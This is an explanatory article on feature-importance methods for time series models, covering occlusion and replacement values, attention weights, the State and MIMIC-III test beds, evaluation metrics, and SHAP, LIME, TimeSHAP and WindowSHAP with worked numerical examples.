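# Feature-importance methods for time series models

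## What a time series model sees, and what it means to score its inputs

Feature-importance methods for time series models estimate how much each measurement in a sequence contributed to a model's prediction. A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as a patient's hourly heart rate or the daily price of a share. A multivariate series contains measurements of several quantities over the same period. Neural networks can classify or forecast such series accurately without showing how they reached an answer, and a doctor who receives an alarm may want to know whether falling blood pressure or a quirk of the records triggered it. Researchers developed the first importance scores for image classifiers, where the scores mark regions of a picture. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) noted in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* that time series had received very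 little attention by comparison.

A multivariate series is a table X with T rows, one for each time step, and d columns, one for each feature. A *reading* x(t, i) is one entry of the table, the value of feature i at step t. The table holds T × d readings, so 48 hourly steps of 31 features make 1,488 readings. A trained model f turns the table into an output f(X). Some models give a single output after the last step, such as the probability that a patient will die, given two days of records. Others give an output at every step, such as a risk updated each hour from the readings so far. The second kind makes T predictions, and each may need its own explanation because a reading from hour 10 can affect the outputs for hours 10 to 48 but not the earlier ones.

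Most models in this literature are neural networks of three types. A recurrent network processes the steps in order and updates its memory, a list of numbers, at each step. A temporal convolutional network slides small pattern detectors along the time axis and stacks them in layers, so that the upper layers cover longer stretches of time. For each step, a transformer computes a weighted mixture of the information at other steps, and these weights are called attention weights.

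A *saliency map* explains one prediction with a table of the same shape as the input, giving each reading an importance score. The scores may be signed, showing whether a reading raised or lowered the output, or unsigned, showing only the size of its effect. To produce the map, the analyst leaves the trained model unchanged and either alters its inputs or computes its gradients. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls such an explanation local because it concerns an individual prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The distinction matters because a lactate reading that has the highest score in one patient's map can score near zero in another's.

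### Occlusion and the replacement value

The simplest way to score a reading is *occlusion*. The analyst replaces the reading with another value r, reruns the model and records how far the output moves. The analyst needs r, the *replacement value*, because most models accept only complete tables. Many papers call it a baseline. Scoring a whole table this way takes T × d extra runs.

Suppose a series has one feature, a heart rate, which is 80, 80, 120 and 118 at four successive hours. Suppose also that the model outputs hour 3 minus hour 2, a crude detector of sudden jumps. Its output is 40. The table shows the occlusion scores for the two hours the model uses, under three replacement values. Hours 1 and 4 score zero under all three.

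| Replacement value | Hour 2 replaced | Hour 3 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 120 − 0 = 120, a change of +80 | 0 − 80 = −80, a change of −120 |
| Mean of the series (99.5) | 120 − 99.5 = 20.5, a change of −19.5 | 99.5 − 80 = 19.5, a change of −20.5 |
| Previous value (80) | 120 − 80 = 40, no change | 80 − 80 = 0, a change of −40 |

The model and the patient are the same in every row, yet hour 2 appears to lower the output by 80, raise it by 19.5, or have no effect. Replacing hour 2 with r changes the output by 80 − r, and replacing hour 3 with r changes it by r − 120. The two changes always add up to −40, the loss of the whole jump, and r determines how that loss is split between the two hours.

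In the last row, hour 2 scores zero even though the model always subtracts it, because hour 1 held the same number and the replacement therefore left the value unchanged. A heart rate of 80 is also unremarkable in itself. It matters only because it makes the 120 that follows a jump; if hour 2 had been 118, the same 120 would have produced an output of 2. The importance belongs to the pair of readings, but a method that scores one reading at a time has to assign it to one or the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the same difficulty with a trading rule that sells just after a price peak. Recognising a peak takes three consecutive prices, so no single price explains the decision.

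Crabbé and van der Schaar call methods *static* when they treat all T × d readings as unrelated features and ignore which ones are neighbours in time. Static methods include occlusion with a fixed value and the usual forms of SHAP and LIME, which replace many readings at once in varying combinations. A *time-aware* method uses the order of the readings when it groups, replaces or scores them. Replacing a reading with the previous one is a small step in that direction, but the example shows that this alone does not make the scores better.

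The replacement value raises a second problem. The series 80, 0, 120, 118 is an *off-distribution input*, meaning that a model trained on real patients will have seen almost nothing like it. The toy model subtracts correctly on any numbers, but a neural network's output on such an input may mean little. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, point out that accuracy may fall after some readings are removed because the altered data is unlike the training data, rather than because important information was lost. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, saw this effect on artificial series with an upward trend, where random replacements often fell outside the plausible range and made the importance scores noisy.

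In response, researchers have tried many replacements. Covert and colleagues compared 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, using replacements that included zeros, default values, blurring, draws from other examples in the data and outputs of a generative model. Among time series methods, Tonekaboni and colleagues compared uniform random draws with draws from the same feature's values elsewhere in the dataset. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a weighted average of the neighbouring hours. *CoLaX* (2026) fills gaps by linear interpolation to avoid artificial spikes. In the toy series, a straight line from hour 1 to hour 3 would change hour 2 by −20, to 100. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran their clinical tests in three ways: deleting the measurement, replacing it with the training-set median,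 and replacing it with the patient's own nearest value of the same variable. They could delete measurements because most of their models take a list of events rather than a full table.

Even replacing a value with zero has different effects depending on how the data were scaled. Many pipelines first rescale each feature to an average of 0, so replacing a value with zero sets it to the training-set average, a far milder change than setting an unscaled heart rate to zero.

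Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the model's output over the values that the missing feature could plausibly take given all the others. They show that only this choice agrees with the standard axioms of probability, which is a strong argument against filling in zeros. The method has two difficulties with time series. Estimating the plausible values takes a second model, which has errors of its own. Neighbouring readings are also so similar that a plausible value often nearly equals the original, so a reading the model relies on can score close to zero, as hour 2 did.

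### Attention weights as scores

Transformers and some recurrent models seem to provide importance scores without a separate method, since their attention weights already attach a number to each step or variable. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that in recurrent text models these weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and that very different weights often produced the same prediction. *CVTA* (2026), which presents an attention-based forecasting model for irregular series, reports that masking the three most attended variables raised the squared error by 0.0417, while masking the three least attended left it almost unchanged. Both findings can hold, because weights can influence a prediction even if other weights would produce the same one. The architecture also matters. When Yeo and colleagues removed the top-scored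 measurements from clinical records, removing those chosen by attention changed the prediction nearly as much as removing those chosen by a standard gradient method on one model (0.053 against 0.060), but far less on another (0.016 against 0.067).

### The State data and the MIMIC-III task

Two test beds recur throughout this literature, and both go back to Tonekaboni and colleagues. The *State data* are artificial. Crabbé and van der Schaar's version has 1,000 series of 200 steps and three features. At each step a hidden process is in one of two states, which determines the typical values of the features: around 0.1, 1.6 and 0.5 in the first state, and around −0.1, −0.4 and −1.5 in the second. Each step also has a yes-or-no label. The probability of a "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the value of feature 2 in the first state and of feature 3 in the second. For example, if feature 2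 is 1.6 in the first state, the probability is 0.83. Feature 1 is never used to set the label. The model learns to predict the labels from the feature values, without being given the state.

Because the rule is known, researchers know which readings are relevant and can check a saliency map against them. The two groups label relevance differently, however. Crabbé and van der Schaar mark one reading as relevant at every step, 200 out of 600. Tonekaboni and colleagues mark the relevant feature only when the state changes. A method that scores feature 2 highly throughout the first state is right by the first set of labels but mostly wrong by the second, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

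Neither key quite describes what a good model does. The model has to infer the hidden state from the readings, and features 2 and 3 both shift by about 2 units when the state changes, so an accurate model has reason to use both at every step. A map that gives some credit to each may describe the model correctly and still lose points. The order of the steps may also matter little, because both papers print a transition table in which the chances of the next state are 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the current state is. If the table is accurate, the state at each step is an independent draw, and a model can learn almost nothing about the present from the past. Tonekaboni and colleagues also describe transition probabilities that vary over time, so their generating code may be more complex than the printed table.

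The *MIMIC-III task* is to predict whether a patient will die from 48 hourly steps of data. The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Tonekaboni and colleagues selected 22,988 admissions, averaged the measurements within each hour and trained a recurrent network on vital signs, laboratory results and fixed facts such as age and gender. Its AUC was 0.79, meaning that if we pair a patient who died with one who survived, the network gave the higher risk to the one who died in about 79% of pairs. Crabbé and van der Schaar, who prepared the data in the same way, count 31 features.

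Many of the 1,488 readings in each table are filled in or repeated. The researchers replaced missing vital signs with an average and missing laboratory results with the last recorded value. One blood test result can therefore repeat for many hours, and a patient's age repeats for all 48. Occluding one of these repeated values with the value from the hour before changes nothing, even if the model depends heavily on the test.

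No one knows which readings in these records mattered, so researchers use the *deletion test*, in which they replace the top-scored readings and measure how much the prediction changes. The dataset is still in use. Yeo and colleagues drew 28,626 stays with 135 variables from it, and also used its successor, MIMIC-IV.

### Precision, recall, faithfulness and stability

Where the relevant readings are known, two measures summarise how well a map finds them. Crabbé and van der Schaar first rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. They then pick a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and select every reading that scores at least τ. Let A be the set of truly relevant readings and S(τ) the selected set. Precision is the share of selected readings that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant readings that the method selected:

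P(τ) = |A ∩ S(τ)| / |S(τ)|

R(τ) = |A ∩ S(τ)| / |A|

*AUP* and *AUR* are the areas under these two curves as τ runs from 0 to 1, or equivalently, precision and recall averaged over all thresholds. On the State data, under the answer key with one relevant reading per step, a method that selected every reading would have perfect recall and a precision of one third.

In the heart-rate example, the relevant readings are hours 2 and 3, and each reading's score is the size of the change in the model's output when that reading is replaced. Replacing with zero gives rescaled scores of 0, 0.67, 1 and 0. Recall is then 1 up to a threshold of 0.67 and 0.5 above it, so AUR is 0.83. Replacing with the series mean raises hour 2's score to 0.95 and AUR to 0.98. Replacing with the previous value lowers hour 2's score to 0 and AUR to 0.5. AUP is 1 in all three cases because every reading selected at any threshold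 is relevant.

The first two maps rank the four readings identically but differ in AUR, so a method can raise its AUR by pushing its scores towards 1. The same papers also report AUROC and AUPRC, which are useful as a check because they depend only on the order of the scores. Ismail and colleagues compute AUP and AUR differently. They weight each reading by its score and take the curves over growing amounts of removed saliency, so their figures can't be compared directly with the others.

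*Faithfulness* is how well a saliency map reflects what the model's output depends on. AUP and AUR measure it only indirectly, because they compare the map with the rule that generated the labels. A trained model may follow that rule imperfectly or, as Ismail and colleagues stress, need only some of the informative readings. *Stability* is how little the map changes under small changes to the input, the method's settings or the random seed. A method can have either property without the other. One that always gave the top score to the last hour would be perfectly stable, but in the heart-rate example it would highlight a reading that the model never uses.

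## SHAP and LIME when every reading counts as a separate feature

Occlusion replaces one reading at a time, so it scores a reading 0 if another reading alone would produce the same output. For example, a model might output 1 (an alarm) if the heart rate exceeds 100 at hour 3 or hour 4, and 0 otherwise. With the same four heart rates, 80, 80, 120 and 118, replacing only hour 3 with 80 leaves the alarm on because of hour 4, and vice versa. Both hours score 0, although the alarm depends entirely on them. SHAP and LIME avoid this because they replace readings in combination. Neither was designed for time series, so analysts first flatten the table into a list of T × d features.

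### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the readings and the payoff is the model's output. Let M be the number of readings, and let v(S) be the output when the model receives only the readings in the set S, with replacement values in all the other places. The score of reading i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

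where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when reading i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the readings in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change that reading i makes when the analyst restores the readings one by one in a random order. In the alarm example, hour 3 switches the alarm on if it comes before hour 4 and changes nothing if it comes after, so it scores ½. Hour 4 also scores ½, and the first two hours score 0.

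Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this idea to model predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called the method SHAP. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with every reading absent. If a model changes so that a reading contributes more whichever other readings are present, that reading's score cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values guarantee both properties while giving absent features a score of zero. This result assumes that v is already defined, so it doesn't determine how to fill in the absent readings.

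A similar effect to the one in the alarm example appears in trained forecasting models. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) scores every reading by how much it reduces the forecast error, and tests this on artificial data in which two features are noisy copies of one signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing readings one at a time credited the pair with 50% of the accuracy lost when both features were removed together, while Shapley values credited it with 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the figures were 84% for one-at-a-time removal and 72% for Shapley values, but the results varied too much to tell the two methods apart.

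### KernelSHAP and the cost of 1,488 readings

The 1,488 readings of a MIMIC-III table have 2 to the power 1,488 subsets, a number with 448 digits. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out its steps in detail:

1. Draw subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)], where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size.
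2. For each subset S, keep the patient's readings in S, fill the other places from a series in the training data, and run the model. Repeat with other training series and average the outputs to estimate v(S).
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts v(S) by adding up one coefficient for each reading in S, and force it to match exactly when all readings are present and when none are. The coefficients are the scores.

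Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all the subsets, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. By default, the SHAP library uses 2M + 2,048 subsets, and Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the guide to another package, gives the same figure. For 1,488 readings, that makes 5,024 subsets, or about 3.4 for each unknown coefficient. If the analyst averages each subset's prediction over 100 training patients, the model must run 502,400 times.

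The weights favour very small and very large subsets. With 1,488 readings, about a quarter of the subsets drawn in step 1 keep 28 readings or fewer. The model then receives a table in which at least 98% of the values come from another patient and the few original values are scattered, a mixture that few real records resemble.

Zhao and colleagues instead sample whole orders of the readings. They start from a fully masked input, restore the readings one at a time in a random order, then repeat this in the reverse order. Each pass takes M + 1 model runs for M readings and gives one contribution per reading. They tested the method on forecasting models with 168 to 336 readings. With 64 pairs of passes, the scores differed from a more heavily sampled reference by 1% to 4% in five of the six non-linear models, but by 26% for a transformer trained on exchange rates. The same 64 pairs on a MIMIC-III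 table would take about 190,000 runs, and the exchange-rate result suggests that a number of passes that suits one network may be too small for another.

### LIME

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also switches features on and off and fits a linear formula to the outputs, but it weights the samples differently. An altered input z gets the weight exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and the analyst chooses the width σ. Inputs close to the original count most, so the formula describes the model's behaviour near that one case. LIME then keeps only the K most useful features and refits the formula to those. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest with 5,000 samples in under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about 10 minutes. They set K to 10 for images. The same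 setting on a MIMIC-III table would leave 1,478 of the 1,488 readings without a score.

LIME's scores can depend strongly on the kernel width σ. In the alarm example, suppose LIME draws the four on-off combinations of hours 3 and 4 equally often and D² is the number of hours replaced. Each hour then scores 0.02 with σ = 0.5, 0.27 with σ = 1, and close to 0.5 when σ is very large. A narrow width gives nearly the same scores as occlusion, and a wide one gives nearly the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, because such weights do not generally produce Shapley values. For a linear model, however, the weights make no difference, and LIME without its limit of K features gives the same scores as SHAP if both use the same replacement values.

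### Where the order of the readings enters

Crabbé and van der Schaar object that when a method computes Shapley values for every reading separately, "the time ordering is forgotten". Take their rule of selling just after a price peak. Suppose the last three prices are 10, 12 and 11, and the output is 1 for "sell" when the middle price is the highest. The Shapley values depend on what stands in for an absent price:

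| Replacement price | Score of 10 | Score of 12 | Score of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half the time 10.5, half the time 13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With a replacement of 10.5, the price of 12 forms a peak whatever happens to its neighbours, so it gets all the credit. With 13, the replacement also forms a peak between 10 and 11, so the actual price of 12 gets a score of zero. KernelSHAP averages over many training series, which is closer to the last row.

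The criticism is therefore only partly right. The model receives the prices in order in every run, and if the 12 came last there would be no "sell" to explain. Shapley values can also credit all three prices, as in the last row. But the method ignores order when it groups and replaces readings. The formula doesn't use a reading's position, so hour 5 is no closer to hour 6 than to hour 40. KernelSHAP takes all the absent readings from a single training series, which keeps them consistent with one another, but they can conflict with the readings it keeps, so a patient's age may jump from 63 to 81 and back.

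Shapley values give each reading a single number, so they cannot show that the three prices matter only in combination. The same is true of any method that does this, including Crabbé and van der Schaar's own.

### Two readings that predict each other

Neighbouring readings in a series are usually correlated, a property called autocorrelation. Let x1 be a reading at one hour and x2 the same feature an hour later, both measured as differences from their averages. Suppose that x2 is always half of x1, and that this patient has x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. Consider three models:

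- Model A outputs x2.
- Model B outputs x2 + 0.5 × x1.
- Model C outputs x2 + 0.5 × (x2 − 0.5 × x1). The bracket is zero for every real patient, so C always gives the same output as A.

There are two ways to fill the place of an absent reading. *Marginal removal* draws the value from the training data without regard to the readings that remain. *Conditional removal*, the rule that Covert and colleagues favour, draws it from the values that are plausible given the readings that remain. The scores are:

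| Model | Output | Marginal: x1, x2 | Conditional: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| C | 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For a linear model, marginal removal gives each reading a score equal to its coefficient times its distance from the average. Model C simplifies to 1.5 × x2 − 0.25 × x1, so x1 scores −0.25 × 2 = −0.5. Conditional removal can give a nonzero score to a reading the model never uses, as it does for x1 in model A. Restoring x1 first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, because x1 = 2 fixes x2 at 1. Restoring x1 second changes nothing, so x1 scores the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5.

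### Which removal rule is right

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal. Because conditional values are hard to estimate, they approximated them with marginal values by assuming that the features are independent. Later researchers disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation was the mistake.

Aas and colleagues kept the conditional definition of Shapley values. They warn that assuming that features are independent can produce "very wrong" explanations even for a linear model, and they extended KernelSHAP to estimate the conditional distribution of the absent features. In their simulations, the extended method came closer to the conditional Shapley values, but this doesn't show whether those values are the right target.

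Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, kept marginal removal, the approximation to conditional removal. Their example is a model that outputs x1, where x1 and x2 are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and conditional removal credits half of that to x2, even though the model ignores x2. They distinguish a feature in the world from the value entered into the model. Blood pressure at one hour may affect blood pressure at the next, but an analyst can change one entry in the table and leave the others alone. Marginal removal measures the effect of that change, so it doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another.

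Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loan records to predict default, then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of importance. Predicted risk fell much faster when marginal scores set the order. This is close to guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model equals the change in output from setting that feature to its average. In a second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and conditional scores found more of the 40. A sparse model may use only one of several genes that carry the same information, so marginal scores can miss the others. In a third case, they left body mass index out of a mortality model, and conditional removal still gave it credit because it correlates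 with waist size and other inputs. They suggest that this could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses causal knowledge to split a feature's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that acts through other features. If x1 causes x2 in the toy example, then under model A the 0.5 attributed to x1 is entirely indirect. The time order of readings helps determine the direction of causation, since a later reading cannot cause an earlier one, but a third factor may still affect both.

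Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two removal rules generally agree only when the features are independent. Readings in a time series are usually far from independent. Suppose a mortality model receives the patient's age at each of 48 hours but uses only the copy at hour 48. Marginal removal gives that copy all the credit. Conditional removal splits the credit equally among all 48 copies, because any one of them reveals the rest. An analyst needs the marginal map to see which entries the network uses and the conditional map to see where the information lies.

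### DAG-faithfulness

The July 2026 preprint *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* built a broader criticism on cases like models A, B and C. It concerns global explanations of forecasting models, in which scores are averaged over a dataset. The preprint represents dependence with a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow runs from a reading to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that reading when all the others are known. An explanation gives a second graph, with an arrow from every reading that scores above a threshold. The explanation is *DAG-faithful* if the two graphs imply the same independence relations.

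The preprint reduces this to two conditions:

- *On-manifold evaluation*: two models that agree on all realistic inputs must receive the same scores.
- *Conditional separation*: a reading must score zero if the output does not depend on it once the other readings are known.

In the toy example, marginal removal violates on-manifold evaluation because it gives x1 a score of 0 under A and −0.5 under C. Conditional removal violates conditional separation because it gives x1 a score of 0.5 under A.

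The experiments used the same three kinds of model. For A and B, the preprint's experiments included random variation in the link between x1 and x2. Without it, B would equal 2 × x2 on all real data, and no one could tell from any data whether B uses x1. The table gives the average size of the score for x1. TimeSHAP, ShapTime and TS-MULE are versions of SHAP and LIME that group readings by time.

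| Method | Model A (should be 0) | Model B (should be above 0) | Model C (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP fail only on model C, as do the gradient methods tested in the preprint. ShapTime also gives x1 a large score under A. In the preprint, TS-MULE's score of 0.01 under A counts as a failure, but Dynamask's score of 0.01 under B counts as a success. A threshold of 0.05 would reverse both results.

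According to one of the proofs, SHAP gives x1 a non-zero score under model A with either removal rule, which conflicts with this table. The score is non-zero with conditional removal but zero with marginal removal, as the preprint's own KernelSHAP result confirms. The theorem, that SHAP is not DAG-faithful in general, still holds because model C shows this for marginal removal.

Another proof scores x1 by how far the expected output moves when only x1 is known. This score cannot distinguish model A from a model that outputs x2 − x1, because x1 = 2 moves the expected output by +1 in model A and −1 in the other, and the score ignores the sign. The preprint extends this result to SHAP and LIME, but marginal SHAP does distinguish the two models, giving x1 a score of 0 in model A and −2 in the other.

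According to the preprint, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask come closest to meeting the two conditions because they replace readings with values that fit the surrounding data. The results only weakly support this. FIT and WinIT give x1 a score of zero in all three models, as a method that always returned zero would, so they miss the one real dependence. The preprint describes them as only partially reliable and leaves building a method that meets both conditions as an open problem.

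The toy models are enough to refute a claim that a method is always faithful, because that takes only one counterexample. They do not show how often trained networks behave like model C, or how large the errors are when they do. Exact links between readings occur in practice. For example, all 48 copies of a patient's age are identical, so a network could add five times the age at hour 10 and subtract five times the age at hour 11 without changing any real prediction. Marginal SHAP would report two large scores of opposite sign. Training does not rule out such weights, although common techniques that penalise large weights discourage them. On-manifold evaluation would require the scores to ignore these weights, but the weights would change the prediction if a data error made the two copies differ.

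Zhao and colleagues trained nine forecasting models, covering three datasets and three architectures, three times each. They ranked the readings by Shapley value, using training-set averages in place of absent readings, and then deleted readings in that order. When they also replaced the deleted readings with averages, this ranking damaged the forecasts more than one-at-a-time removal did in 26 of 27 runs. When they instead filled the gaps with values predicted from the remaining readings, it did more damage in only 11 of 27. Those predictions were poor on one dataset, but excluding it left the Shapley ranking ahead in just 5 of 18 runs. The choice of removal rule barely affected which part of the input window appeared most important on average. In eight of the nine models, the centre of the most important feature's profile moved by about one time step or less.

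## SHAP and LIME applied to events, windows and segments

Scoring 1,488 readings one by one takes a lot of computation, and it spreads the credit for one slow change in blood pressure across many nearly identical values. A common fix is to score groups of neighbouring readings. The analyst switches all the readings in a group on or off together and computes one Shapley value, or one LIME coefficient, for the group. In the earlier alarm example, a group that contains both hours 3 and 4 gets the full score of 1, and even plain occlusion detects its importance, because replacing both hours at once turns off the alarm.

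Cutting the 48 hours of a MIMIC-III table into six-hour windows gives each of the 31 features eight windows, so KernelSHAP scores 248 groups instead of 1,488 readings. Its default number of subsets falls from 5,024 to 2,544. With 100 training patients as replacements, the number of model runs falls from 502,400 to 254,400. The regression also has about 10 subsets for each unknown score, up from 3.4. The altered tables are only slightly more realistic. About a quarter of the subsets keep 11 groups or fewer, so more than 95% of the values in those tables still come from another patient, though the values that remain form unbroken six-hour stretches.

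Grouping saves computation only if the analyst forms the groups before computing the scores. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining anomaly alarms in industrial plants, computes 44 scores, one for each sensor or actuator, however long the input window is. Its running time stayed nearly constant as the window grew, whereas computing a SHAP value for every reading and then adding them up soon took more than a second per window, too slow for real-time use.

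The two procedures can also give different answers. In Zhao and colleagues' test with two noisy copies of one signal, the pair received about its full joint value when single readings were scored, but 347% of that value when whole features were scored, with large differences between runs. Removing one copy's entire history while keeping the other produces a very unrealistic input.

### TimeSHAP

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, adapted KernelSHAP to recurrent networks. Their test case was a model at the fraud-detection company Feedzai that reads a bank client's logins, transactions and changes to account settings, and estimates whether someone has taken over the account. Earlier applications of SHAP to such networks altered only the latest event and left the network's memory unchanged, so the latest event received all the credit. TimeSHAP alters the whole sequence and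 produces scores at three levels:

- *Event scores*: replace every feature of one event with its training-set average. A MIMIC-III table would have 48 of these, one per hour.
- *Feature scores*: replace one feature at every step. The same table would have 31.
- *Cell scores*: replace single readings, but only the ones that look important, and group the rest.

The median sequence in the fraud data had 138.5 events, far too many for an exact calculation. TimeSHAP therefore merges the distant past into one group, a step called pruning:

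1. Split the sequence into an older and a newer block. At first the newer block holds only the latest event.
2. Run the model with both blocks, with neither, and with each one alone. The older block's score is ½ [v(old) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(new)].
3. If the size of that score is below a tolerance η, merge the older block into a single group and stop. Otherwise move the split one event further back and repeat.

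Cell scores build on these results. Bento and colleagues give an example with 60 events of 10 features, or 600 readings, in which pruning has merged the oldest 53 events. Suppose that two events and three features score above a second threshold. Each of the six readings where they cross gets its own score. The other unpruned readings of each important event or feature form a group, which adds five. The pruned readings form another group, and all remaining readings form the last. These 13 groups have 8,192 subsets, few enough to calculate the scores exactly.

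On 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged as fraud, pruning with a tolerance of 0.025 cut the median length from 138.5 events to 14. The share of sequences short enough to compute exact event scores with at most 32,000 subsets rose from 10% to 58%. Bento and colleagues also repeated the calculation ten times and found that pruning reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times, so a score still varied between runs by about as much as its average size.

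In one flagged sequence of 286 events with a fraud score of 0.84, the transaction under review contributed only 0.001. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the preceding transaction 0.24. This matches a pattern analysts recognise from stolen accounts, in which a settings change is followed by a login and then transfers. Across all flagged sequences, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. The client's age also ranked high, and a later audit found more false alarms among older clients. These checks are informative, but Bento and colleagues did not run a ground-truth test or a deletion test.

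ShapTime applies the same idea to forecasting. It assigns Shapley values to stretches of time, and Zhao and colleagues aim to use these values to improve the forecasts.

### WindowSHAP

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, in *WindowSHAP*, criticise TimeSHAP for assuming that the earliest steps matter least. The criticism is only partly fair, because if an early event matters, the older block's score stays above the tolerance and the split keeps moving back until it has passed that event. TimeSHAP then merges few events, and one fraud sequence still had 1,130 after pruning. A more serious weakness is that the older block's score is a signed total. If one old event raises the risk by 0.20 and another lowers it by 0.19, the block scores 0.01 and TimeSHAP merges both, hiding their separate effects.

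WindowSHAP gives each feature its own windows along the whole series. It comes in three versions.

*Stationary* WindowSHAP uses windows of equal length, as in the 248-group example, and divides each window's score equally among its readings. The readings' scores therefore still add up to the change in the prediction.

*Sliding* WindowSHAP moves one window along the series and averages the results, so that a reading near the edge of one window is nearer the middle of another. At each position, it splits each feature's readings into two groups, those inside the window and those outside it. On the MIMIC-III table, a six-hour window that moves three hours at a time has 15 positions, with 62 groups at each. At KernelSHAP's default budget, this takes 32,580 subsets in total, over six times as many as scoring every reading separately. The averaged scores may not add up to the change in the prediction.

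*Dynamic* WindowSHAP begins with one window per feature and halves every window whose score exceeds a threshold. It stops when no window exceeds the threshold or when it reaches a maximum number of windows. This gives finer detail where scores are high, but like TimeSHAP's pruning, it misses contributions that cancel out. If one reading in a window contributes +0.2 and another contributes −0.2, the window's score is zero and the algorithm never splits it. The published algorithm also compares the signed score with the threshold, so it doesn't split a window that strongly lowers the prediction.

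Nayebi and colleagues tested the three versions on records of brain-injury and intensive-care patients. For series of 120 hours, merging ten neighbouring hours cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. They also report better results than KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP on tests that replace the top-scored readings. One test subtracts each of these readings from the series' maximum, which would turn the heart rates 80, 80, 120 and 118 into 40, 40, 0 and 2. A network's response to such values is weak evidence of how it makes predictions for real patients.

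### Shared scores and misplaced boundaries

The same four heart rates show what we lose by grouping hours. The model again outputs the hour 3 rate minus the hour 2 rate, which is 40. The table gives each hour's score under three groupings, with each group's Shapley value divided equally among its hours.

| Groups | Replacement value 0 | Replacement value 99.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each hour alone | 0, −80, 120, 0 | 0, 19.5, 20.5, 0 |
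| Hours 1–2, hours 3–4 | −40, −40, 60, 60 | 9.75, 9.75, 10.25, 10.25 |
| Hour 1, hours 2–3, hour 4 | 0, 20, 20, 0 | 0, 20, 20, 0 |

In the second row, hours 1 and 4 receive the same scores as their neighbours, although the model never uses them. The boundary also falls in the middle of the jump, so the replacement value determines how much each side receives. In the last row, the jump lies inside one group. Replacing both hours with the same number makes the difference zero, so the group scores 40 whatever the number is. Putting the whole jump in one group therefore removes the dependence on the replacement value seen with occlusion in the first example. This cancellation is exact only because the model subtracts one reading from the other.

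Longer windows split fewer patterns but locate important readings less precisely. A pattern of three consecutive hours, such as a peak, can start at 46 places in a 48-hour series. Six-hour windows split the pattern at 14 of those places, or 30%. Twelve-hour windows split it at only 6, or 13%, but each score then covers twelve readings instead of six.

When groups of readings differ in length, it also matters how each group's score is divided among its readings. If a ten-hour segment scores 0.3 and each hourly reading gets the full 0.3, the readings' scores add up to 3. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which compares eight ways of segmenting series on four classifiers, introduces a normalisation by segment length so that the readings' scores add up to the segment's score.

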